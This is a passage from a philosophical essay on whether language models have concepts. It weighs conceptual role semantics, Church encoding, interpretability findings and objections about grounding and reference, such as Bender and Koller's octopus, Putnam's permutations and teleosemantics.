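San Francisco has no king, but people can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate. Piantadosi and Hill also mention "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine". A defender of reference can easily reply that these examples are phrases built from words that do refer, such as "aphid" and "accordion". "Phlogiston" is a better example. Chemists reasoned with it for decades although there is no such substance, and because it is a single word, it cannot get its meaning from the referents of its parts.

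Terms like "phlogiston" show that some words can be meaningful without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary can. The chemists who used "phlogiston" explained it by its connection to metal, ash and flame, which their other words referred to. A text-only model might lack reference for every word it has, like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns words by eavesdropping and could not pick out a coconut.

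Piantadosi and Hill support the claim about theories with an example of a change in a neighbouring concept. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. They also borrow an example from psychology, the category "prime numbers or apples". It seems arbitrary until one hears about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. The category then makes sense as a list of things to talk to her about.

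These examples show that people use background theories to organise categories, but they are weaker evidence that the theories are part of the concepts. Someone who distinguishes the concept POSTAGE STAMP from a person's conception of stamps could accept the credit card example and say that only the conception had changed. This is probably the most important philosophical disagreement about the argument, and evidence about language models cannot settle it.

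### Text as a projection of thought

Piantadosi and Hill compare learning conceptual roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. The movements contain information about gravity because gravity produced them. Similarly, text contains information about conceptual roles because people used their concepts to produce it. But text omits much of the thought behind it. Someone who writes "I forgot the stamp" doesn't mention the letter, the payment or the worry about delivery. Piantadosi and Hill call text a low-dimensional projection of the patterns in which people use concepts, and they cite a result about dynamical systems to show that such a projection can contain more information than it seems to.

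A pendulum is a simple case. Its state at any moment consists of two numbers, its position and its velocity. Suppose that a camera records only the position. A single reading at the lowest point leaves open whether the pendulum is swinging left or right. But if it was at its far left a quarter of a period earlier, it must now be moving right at top speed. For small swings, the position is x(t) = A cos(ωt) and the velocity is v(t) = −Aω sin(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω measures how fast it repeats. The position a quarter of a period T earlier was x(t − T/4) = A sin(ωt), so

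v(t) = −ω x(t − T/4).

Two readings of position therefore give the whole state. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that if a system's states form a smooth space of d dimensions, 2d + 1 readings of one quantity, spaced out in time, are generally enough to reconstruct that space.

The analogy with text is loose. Takens's theorem is about a single system that follows fixed rules, whereas text comes from billions of people, some of whom are joking or lying. The reconstruction also preserves only features that survive a smooth change of coordinates, so nobody could tell from the record alone whether the readings came from a pendulum or from a weight on a spring. This limit is serious if content requires reference as well as role, but it doesn't matter if role is all there is to content. Piantadosi and Hill conclude only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner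 could deduce from text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that training can recover hidden structure. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. One source they use as an illustration repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts with no idea where the source is in its cycle and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 to it being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to it being the random digit. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random digit and that a 0 comes next. Predicting well therefore requires keeping track of the probabilities of the hidden states, which the researchers call a belief state.

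In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and produced the tokens A, B and C. The possible belief states formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

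Another source produced two random digits followed by a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. For this source, many distinct belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token, so a model that stored only that prediction would lose the distinctions between them. The trained model kept those distinctions, since distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in the next-token prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that a network trained to predict the next token can represent more than facts about the next token. It does not show that ordinary text contains enough information to recover the role of POSTAGE STAMP. The sources in these experiments had only a few hidden states and the researchers knew all the rules, whereas nobody has a complete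 description of the process that produces human writing.

Piantadosi and Hill's other example of recovery is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is never given a zinc ion, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The example supports the claim about training, and it also shows why recovery is not enough for a concept. AlphaFold has learned the traces that zinc leaves in the shapes of proteins, but this gives no reason to think it can combine a representation of zinc with others in new thoughts or draw conclusions about zinc in general.

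### Church encoding

Even if training can recover relations, it may still be unclear how relations alone could turn a meaningless state into a symbol for AND. In *The Computational Origin of Representation*, Piantadosi (2021) complains that conceptual role semantics has remained vague about what a role is because nobody had implemented it. He proposes using Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic for building expressions in one system that act on each other just as the items in another system do.

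Piantadosi's starting system has two basic operations, S and K, and neither has anything to do with truth:

- K x y → x
- S x y z → (x z)(y z)

K keeps its first input and throws away the second. S gives its third input to each of the other two and then applies the first result to the second. An expression such as K K, which has too few inputs to do anything, waits for more. Piantadosi defines:

- TRUE = K K
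- FALSE = K
- AND = S (S (S S)) (K (K K))

Now give AND two inputs, x and y. Applying the rules for S and K repeatedly leads through these stages:

1. AND x y → S (S S) x (K K) y
2. → S S (K K) (x (K K)) y
3. → S (x (K K)) K y
4. → (x (K K) y) (K y)

If x is TRUE, the first bracket becomes K K (K K) y, which reduces to K y. The whole expression is then (K y)(K y), which reduces to y. If x is FALSE, the first bracket becomes K (K K) y, which reduces to K K. The whole expression is then (K K)(K y), which reduces to K, and K is FALSE. So "TRUE AND y" has the same value as y, and "FALSE AND y" is always FALSE. This is the truth table for "and", although swapping the labels TRUE and FALSE would turn it into the table for "or".

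The string of S's and K's works as AND only because of how it acts on the expressions for TRUE and FALSE, and those work as truth values only because of how AND, OR and NOT act on them. Piantadosi presents this as an implementation of conceptual role semantics. It also answers the worry that a system would already need logical concepts in order to acquire them. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) uses the same reasoning against Fodor's view that most concepts are innate, arguing that a concept can be made from the basic operations of a computing system instead of from other concepts.

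Piantadosi's program searches for suitable expressions, favouring those that are short and quick to evaluate. Suppose it is told only that spring follows winter. It could encode winter as K, spring as S and "the season after" as K S, because K S K reduces to S. But K S S also reduces to S, so spring would follow spring. This encoding fails once the program is also told that summer follows spring. Each additional fact rules out more encodings, and one that fits all the facts can then produce correct answers to new questions. The program learned encodings for logic, numbers, family trees and simple grammars in this way.

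Part of a role may still not determine a state's content, as one of Piantadosi's own examples shows. In the usual five-digit code for negative numbers, 11011 stands for −5, and adding 1 gives 11100, which stands for −4. In a machine that has only positive numbers, 11011 stands for 27, and adding 1 also gives 11100, which stands for 28. We can't tell from addition alone which number the pattern stands for, so we would have to look at other operations to see, for example, whether the machine treats the number as less than zero.

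Church encoding shows that a system without logical symbols can acquire states with logical roles, but not that language models have done so. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a neural network's training might find encodings of this general kind in numbers and weights. According to the survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), Piantadosi's encodings are also limited because the learner must compute them afresh for each domain and cannot reuse them. This matters for concept attribution because concepts have to be reusable.

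### From single features to general principles

The best example of such an encoding comes from a network much simpler than a chatbot. Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer that researchers trained on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. After about 10,000 passes through its examples, the network switched from memorised answers to a general method, a change known as grokking. The researchers found that it represented each number as an angle and added the angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It did this on five circles at once, each turning at a different speed, because together they separate the right answer from its neighbours more sharply than one circle could.

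The network's states for 55 and 71 interact as the numbers do, just as the expressions for TRUE and AND interact as the logical items do. So training can produce states with the right mathematical role, at least when the task is small and exact. But the network can use these states only for this one kind of sum, and can't use them to count anything.

Beckmann and Queloz treat this network as an example of principled understanding, the highest of three tiers, in which a model has a compact procedure that covers a whole class of facts. The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model has features that bring together many manifestations of one thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that changes what the model says when researchers amplify it. In the middle tier,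 state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and tracks changes, such as those in the state of a board game.

The lowest tier matters most for attributing concepts. Beckmann and Queloz add to Piantadosi and Hill's case by saying where in a model the relevant relations might be. When the feature for "cat" becomes active, a later component can activate "mammal" and "furriness", and these links are the model's counterpart of a conceptual role. But the same component also stores facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual links from factual ones but set aside the old dispute about whether that line can be drawn sharply. A conceptual role theorist who thinks that only some links belong to a concept cannot set that dispute aside, because the model stores both kinds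 in the same weights and nothing marks the difference.

Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a model is a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which several routes to an answer run in parallel and some are crude. In one study they cite, a model had a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms could override it when the premises were implausible. They count this against trusting the model. Piantadosi and Hill mention a similar influence of content on reasoning as evidence *for* their view, because people show it too. Both can be right about the facts, since they have different standards in mind. The bias is part of the match if the relevant role is the one a concept actually has in human thought, but it is an error if the relevant role is the one that logic prescribes.

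### Five positions on meaning in language models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, places the view that models have only inferential meaning among five positions in the literature:

- Models have syntax and no semantics.
- They have inferential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions, but no reference.
- They have both, and their reference comes from a similarity between their internal structure and the structure of the world.
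- They have both, and their reference comes from taking part in chains of communication with human speakers.
- They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback also have reference.

Søgaard assigns Piantadosi and Hill to the second position, but this is a little too simple because they allow reference to be part of a role. Søgaard's own view is a sixth position, in which reference can come from both internal structure and chains of communication. Colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, and proper names mainly from communication.

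Søgaard argues that models have inferential semantics because they are too small to memorise all their training text. They therefore have to guess well, which requires knowing, for example, that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Søgaard equates having inferential semantics with having a world model, defined as a broad network of concepts, or stand-ins for concepts, connected by recognisable relations. On this definition, even a database such as WordNet, which lists relations between English words, can be a world model. That makes the claim easier to establish but less useful for attributing concepts, since a database draws no inferences. Piantadosi sets a stricter condition, that the states must act on one another, and denies that looking up an answer in a database involves any semantic content.

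Søgaard rejects the position that favours chatbots by considering a case in which training on feedback happens to leave a model's weights unchanged. On that position, the models before and after training would be identical, but only one would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is less absurd to anyone persuaded by Putnam's thought experiment, in which twins who are identical inside refer to different liquids.

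Goldstein and Levinstein also support the affirmative case, arguing that language models meet five conditions drawn from rival theories of representation. The model's states must carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Training can count as selection because it keeps the weights that reduce errors. The argument does not rely on conceptual role semantics, so if they are right, someone who doubts that role fixes content still has reasons to accept that models represent things.

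The condition about reasoning is the closest to conceptual role. One of their examples is a study by Musker and Pavlick that used a theory of how people decide whether to apply words such as "mop". According to the theory, people consider what the object was made for, its physical structure, what the user wants and what the user does with it. The structure and the action should matter more because they are closer to the result. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories that spoiled one factor at a time. Every change made GPT-4 less likely to apply the word, and the closer factors had larger effects, as they do with people. One would expect this if the model's use of "mop" had the right place in a small theory of tools. Musker and Pavlick were more cautious, because the model's answers to stories do not show how it produced them.

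Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They also acknowledge negative results, such as the failure of models that learn that A is B to answer questions about B. Their conclusion does not attribute concepts to models, since not every representation is a concept.

### Having part of a concept

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models have *part* of what gives human concepts their meaning. A model that has part of a concept's role may or may not partly have the concept, depending on the concept and the theory.

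Suppose a system infers P, and infers Q, from some compound C(P,Q), but never infers C(P,Q) from P and Q. It makes two of the three inferences that Harman requires for the concept AND, but "because" permits those two as well. "The letter came back because it had no stamp" implies that the letter came back and that it had no stamp, but those two facts do not imply that one explains the other. AND has so few basic inferences that losing one leaves the content undetermined, so there is no reason to say that the system has most of the concept.

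POSTAGE STAMP has many more connections. A child may know that stamps go on letters and help them arrive, but not that people have to pay for them. We would naturally say that this child has an incomplete grasp of the concept, because the remaining connections distinguish stamps from envelopes and stickers. A text-only model might be in a similar position if it lacked only the connections to how stamps look and feel.

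Piantadosi and Hill's own example is WATER. They say that learning water's chemical composition enriched the concept and didn't suddenly turn it from meaningless to meaningful. This is a good reason to deny that meaning appears all at once, but it doesn't illustrate partial possession well, because hardly anyone would say that people in 1750 only partly had the concept. They also say that the discovery revised the word's reference, whereas on Putnam's account "water" referred to H2O all along.

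Some versions of conceptual role semantics do not allow a system to have a concept partially. If every connection helps determine a concept's content, a model whose connections differ from ours has a different concept, and has it completely. On Peacocke's theory, a system either meets the possession condition for RED or does not. On Block's two-factor theory, having only the internal factor does not count as having half a meaning.

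The verdict that a model "partly has" a concept makes sense on a theory that counts concepts as the same when their roles are similar enough, and that specifies which connections matter most. The theory does not need an exact threshold. Søgaard notes that a list of two word pairs is not an English-German dictionary, although no particular number of entries turns a list into one. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to a small degree, and language models to a much higher degree. Saying that a model "partly has" POSTAGE STAMP is then informative if one also says which part. For example, a researcher could test the claim that the model connects stamps with payment and delivery and uses those connections in new situations, but cannot recognise a stamp in a photograph.

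## The objection that text alone gives no contact with the world

A model that connects stamps with payment, letters and delivery might only be connecting some of its own states with others. Many critics hold that no number of such connections could make a state be about stamps. They think the model lacks grounding, which is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about.

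### The dictionary, the octopus and the AND-gate

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese characters. The learner could seemingly discover which strings of characters go together but not what any of them refers to. Harnad used the example to pose the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own and not just one that people read into them. He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem.

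A similar problem arises for language models, even though they are neural networks. They compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, and training places the vectors of words with similar uses near one another. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the characters in Harnad's dictionary, but nearness still relates vectors only to one another. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, would solve the problem. Linking the word "stamp" to a stored picture of a stamp would not be enough, because the picture is another representation.

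The best-known version of the objection is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment, which is retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and gradually learns which messages tend to follow which. It then breaks the connection and starts answering A in B's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts, as A does. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Williams points out that the story is most persuasive to someone who already thinks a state can be about coconuts only through a causal or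 informational link with them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument that does not depend on causal contact. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention settled which meaning "bat" had. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words depend on intentions in this way, because any string of letters could have had a different meaning under different conventions, and something has to tie the speaker to one set. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

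Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions. They argue that a model receives "bat" as the same numerical code whichever meaning the writer had in mind, and that it learns only to predict codes. The same kind of network, they add, could just as well process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish. But the code for "bat" is the same only at the model's first step. Once attention has brought in the context, the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. To deny that the model has one, they would have to show that these activations do not represent bats of either kind, which raises the grounding problem again.

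Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply directly to conceptual role semantics. Even if a model conforms perfectly to the rules for "and", so does an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. The same pattern could describe bright and dim lights. They conclude that the rules make "and" mean conjunction only if the items on either side of it already express something true or false, and they think that a model's outputs never do.

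This is a good objection to attributing the concept AND on the basis of a truth table. Harman's conditions are more demanding, since they concern what a thinker accepts, and a gate doesn't accept anything. The parts of a conjunction also have roles of their own. Someone who accepts that a letter is stamped and sealed can conclude that it is ready to post, whereas the gate's inputs only switch the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière even treat "and" as a special case in which structure may be enough for meaning, because the word does not refer to anything. But if the parts of a conjunction get their content only from further roles, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can repeat the objection for the whole network, which might be just an enormous circuit that isn't about anything, despite having far more connections than an AND-gate.

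### One structure, several subject matters

Suppose a model has three internal states, A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 1, and from A to C is 2. If we know only these distances, each of the following interpretations fits.

| Subject matter | A | B | C | What a distance of 1 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | One day |
| Stamps | €1 stamp | €2 stamp | €3 stamp | One euro |
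| Cities | Lisbon | Madrid | Barcelona | About 500 km |
| Cities, reversed | Barcelona | Madrid | Lisbon | About 500 km |

Even someone who knew that the states stood for these cities could not tell whether A was Lisbon or Barcelona. Adding states and relations would rule out some interpretations. A structure with as many connections as POSTAGE STAMP has may fit the postal system better than it fits almost anything else in the world.

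In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can apply it to the example by taking any three things, such as a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon. We define the "schmistance" as 1 from the spoon to the Moon, 1 from the Moon to Napoleon, and 2 from the spoon to Napoleon. The model's states now match these three things exactly. If we can choose any relation, the claim that a structure matches part of the world means only that the world has enough things in it. The natural response is to allow only relations that exist independently of our choice, such as distance or price. That excludes the spoon example but leaves everything in the table.

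Putnam's permutation argument extends the problem to whole languages. Suppose "Oslo" referred to Lima and "Lima" referred to Oslo, and every predicate changed to match, so that "is in Norway" applied to Lima and not to Oslo. "Oslo is in Norway" would still be true, and "Lima is in Norway" would still be false. Every other sentence would also keep its truth value, so every inference that preserved truth would still do so. Unlike Chalmers's exchange of HOT and COLD, this exchange doesn't require symmetrical rules, because the predicates change together with the names. Adding the sentence "'Oslo' refers to a city in Norway" doesn't rule out the exchange, because we can reinterpret "refers" in the same way.

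Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar example about training. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English and exactly the same statistics in its texts, but very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights would not determine whether the model's words had their English or their English* meanings. Like Twin Earth, this is a problem for any theory on which internal role alone fixes reference. Block's two-factor theory avoids this problem only if something supplies the referential factor for a text-only model.

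### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have heard about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models are in a similar position. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen support this idea with an example about a name, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Giuseppe Peano, a mathematician she hasn't heard of before, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false, but it is still about Peano. Her only belief about him is false and she could not pick him out, so the connection between her word and Peano must come from the community that taught it to her. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text also consists of words with histories of use, not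 bare shapes. On this view, the octopus could be using A and B's word for coconuts without having come across a coconut.

Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, perhaps a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models lack it. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder replies. Koch holds that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp rejects the requirement, arguing from involuntary uses of names and from children's speech that people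 can pass on reference by mechanical repetition.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rely on causes alone. They propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source for the name, then when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score, it will be referring to the boxer. This objection assumes that the model has a single state for the name, and Cappelen and Dever could answer it by looking for the source of the state that the name produces in each context. A harder objection is that having a cause is not enough for representation, since most effects do not represent their causes.

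Inheritance also cannot explain how models introduce new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture with typed characters and then give its parts names that nobody has used for them before. They suggest that we could credit the model with an intention to refer if that best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more primitive ability to have an object in mind.

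The main problem with using inherited reference to attribute concepts is that even the words in a railway timetable have it. Inheritance is more relevant to concepts when it depends on something the thinker does. People who defer to experts about elms will withdraw "that's an elm" when a botanist disagrees, along with any conclusions they drew from it. If a model did the same, there would be a better case for saying that its concept of an elm, and not just its word "elm", inherits its reference.

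### Training as a history of selection

A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. Most of them are flies, and eating flies helped its ancestors survive. Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function. On these theories, the state that triggers the snap has the function of tracking flies or food because of this history, so it misrepresents when a pellet sets it off.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this kind of theory to language models. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. First, a state must carry information about something in the world through a causal relation to that thing. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the causal relation indirectly, because the people who wrote it perceive the world and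 act in it.

It is less clear that pretraining provides the right history of selection, because it rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's doubt that next-token prediction can give a model's states functions that concern the world. In an example from Williams, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write. Pretraining on their texts would favour the states that produced this answer.

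Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. Human raters rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide the model's further training, so an answer's score depends partly on how the world is. If training preserves some of the model's internal states because they carry information that helps it give true answers, those states acquire the function of carrying that information. The model can then misrepresent the world, because its states can fail to perform that function.

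Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model has only a second-hand connection to the world, through the raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas a model that is wrong about Poland just gets a lower score from people who know better. Teachers' corrections shape children's concepts too, so indirectness alone is not a serious problem. The more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe, so training favours any mistake they share. When they check their facts, the truth helps to explain their rankings, but so does their approval, and it is unclear which of these the model's states have the function of tracking. Tasks with an independent check avoid this problem. For example, if a program runs a model's code and rewards the model when the code works, nobody's opinion of the code affects the reward.

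It is also unclear how many states this training selects. A model may have acquired its states for stamps in pretraining, and raters may never have ranked an answer about stamps. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best examples are board games, where a model may learn to track the position on the board because this helps it predict the next move. Everyday language is much less constrained than a game, so Butlin's doubt remains for most concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's states might have contents that do not match any human concept.

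### Structural correspondence and the colour studies

Red is more similar to orange than to green. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text have internal states with the same pattern of similarities. They gave prompts containing colour terms to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and measured the distances between the resulting activations. They then compared these with distances in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed to reflect how different two colours look to people. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant on both methods of comparison.

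A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a much larger model. They gave it examples of colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and it did well when asked for the codes of other colours. It also learned spatial terms such as "left" and "northeast" from small grids of typed characters, and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 may have remembered some of the colour codes, since many web pages list them, but memory is a less likely explanation for its success with the rotated grids.

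In 2023 Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. They found that a linear map could accurately translate between the text and image representations, and that larger models matched better. This is stronger evidence than the colour studies provide that text can contain the same structure as another source of information about the world.

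Newman's objection explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière do not conclude from such results that the models' states refer to colours. It is trivial to find some structure or other that a model's states match. The colour studies are still informative, because CIELAB was not invented to fit a language model's activations. But people's use of colour words has a structure similar to that of the colours themselves, so a model could match the colours only because it learned how the words are used.

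Williams argues that a correspondence can give a state its content only if the system exploits it. This requires causal sensitivity: the relations between internal states must affect later processing. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in hue, and the pattern of hues happened to match something outside, the hues would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. In a language model, relations between states can affect processing. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, points out that attention computes relations between activations and so makes the information in them available for further processing. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that adding one particular vector to a model's activations could change an answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and, in another context, from "China" to "Beijing", though adding it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

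The other requirement is success relevance, meaning that the system must do better at its task because its internal structure matches what it represents. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this would not help the frog catch flies. Williams proposes testing the requirement in language models with cases where the facts differ from the statistics of text. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the more frequent pairings, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model with only pretraining, and truer answers for a model trained on human feedback. Existing studies have changed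 how well models' internal maps fit real geography but have not compared this with how well they fit word statistics.

### What the formal results limit

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) summarises a 2021 mathematical result by William Merrill and colleagues. For some languages in which meaning depends on context, no learner can work out from ungrounded text which expressions have the same denotation, even with unlimited data and an oracle that provides some semantic information. The result does not establish how much of a particular language, such as English, a learner could recover from text. Its standard is also strict, since a learner that was right about nearly every expression would still fail.

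Cheng and Cotterell prove a limit on how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from an utterance alone. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it clear, so a question might literally run "have chewing gum?" Suppose that "I", "you" and "she" are equally likely. The uncertainty about the meaning M given the utterance U is then H(M|U) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If the listener can see that the speaker is looking at her, the context C removes all of this uncertainty. In general,

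H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains when the listener has both the utterance and the context, which is 0 bits in the example. I(M;C|U) is the information that the context adds to the utterance, which is 1.585 bits in the example.

If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1),

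where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability p will happen. With three equally likely pronouns, log₂(n − 1) = 1, and the only value that satisfies the inequality is p = 1/3. At that value H₂(p) ≈ 0.918, so the right-hand side is also about 1 − (1.585 − 0.918) = 0.333. More training data cannot improve on a one-in-three guess, because the missing information is not in the utterance. A related theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, such as colours, by limiting how often anyone could come within a chosen distance of the right meaning.

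Cheng and Cotterell tested six models on 904,996 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which left out the pronoun. They estimated a ceiling of about 93 per cent accuracy. A simple rule that read off the pronoun when it was there, and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85 per cent, and the models did little better. They also used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three coloured chips so that another can pick it out. Under one threshold for how close an answer had to be, the estimated ceiling was 70 per cent, and all the models scored below it. People call some noticeably different shades "darkish red", so the words alone often do not determine which shade a player meant.

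These limits are much less of a problem for attributing concepts to language models than they may seem. A person who read "have chewing gum?" with nothing before or after it would face the same limit but still have the concept YOU. Cheng and Cotterell's notion of context includes earlier conversation, which a language model normally receives. Their theorems limit what anyone can recover about a speaker's meaning on one occasion, whereas Piantadosi and Hill's argument concerns what a learner could discover from many texts about how concepts relate. The experiments also measure only whether a meaning can be recovered from an activation, not whether the model uses it.

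### Images, tools and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera to a model does not by itself answer the objection. They imagine recordings of everything that people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict what comes next in them. It would link the word "stamp" to how stamps look, how they feel and how people stick them on envelopes. But like a text-only model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is a real example. It connects words to pictures, but they see no obvious way for this training to give its states a function that concerns the world beyond its data.

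They contrast this with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax." The researchers then moved everything around, told the agent to "pick up a dax", and rewarded it for picking up the right object. Success depended on the object itself, or at least on the virtual one. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière see a similar connection in recent robot models trained on images, language and movements together. In their view, a language model that only translates instructions for a separate robot controller gains no new ability to refer.

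This verdict depends on a theory of content that requires a state to have the right history of selection, so that receiving images cannot be enough. But Harman and Peacocke make perception part of having the concept RED, so on their theories a model that judges a stamp to be red from its look in a photograph meets part of the requirement. A photograph also depends on the stamp in a way that a description does not, since a writer has to choose which features to mention.

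Tools can provide a further connection to the world. A model that looks up today's postal rates has a link to them that does not go through its training text. But the base model, its memory and its tools may each contribute to the answer, and Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open which of them, or which combination, has the content. The octopus is no longer a very good comparison for a system with tools, though it still is for the network alone.

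### Whether the replies rescue or replace the theory

Structural correspondence stays closest to conceptual role semantics because it also holds that relations between internal states help determine what those states are about. Harman could treat Williams's two requirements as an account of which relations belong to a long-arm role. The requirements do not defend a purely internal version of the theory against the objection, because success at a task can depend on things outside the system.

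A name picks out its referent because speakers inherit its reference from others, rather than because of its conceptual role. Lucy refers to Peano even though her only belief about him is false, so the inferences she would draw do almost nothing to determine whom she means. But inheritance can supply the referential factor in Block's theory without changing the internal factor, which is conceptual role. Harman already lets the role of "elm" depend on experts.

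The theory that a state gets its content from its selection history is a rival to conceptual role semantics. Like the view that only chatbots refer, it allows two networks with identical weights to differ in content, which Søgaard finds absurd. Someone who accepts the theory can still study a state's role to find out what training selected, but no longer holds that this role gives the state its content.

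Piantadosi and Hill treat a connection to the world as optional. This seems right for AND but is much harder to defend for POSTAGE STAMP. Putnam's permutations change what words refer to while keeping the same sentences true. If a model has no connection to the world, nothing makes its concept about stamps rather than whatever a permutation would put in their place.

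## The view that concepts require answering to norms

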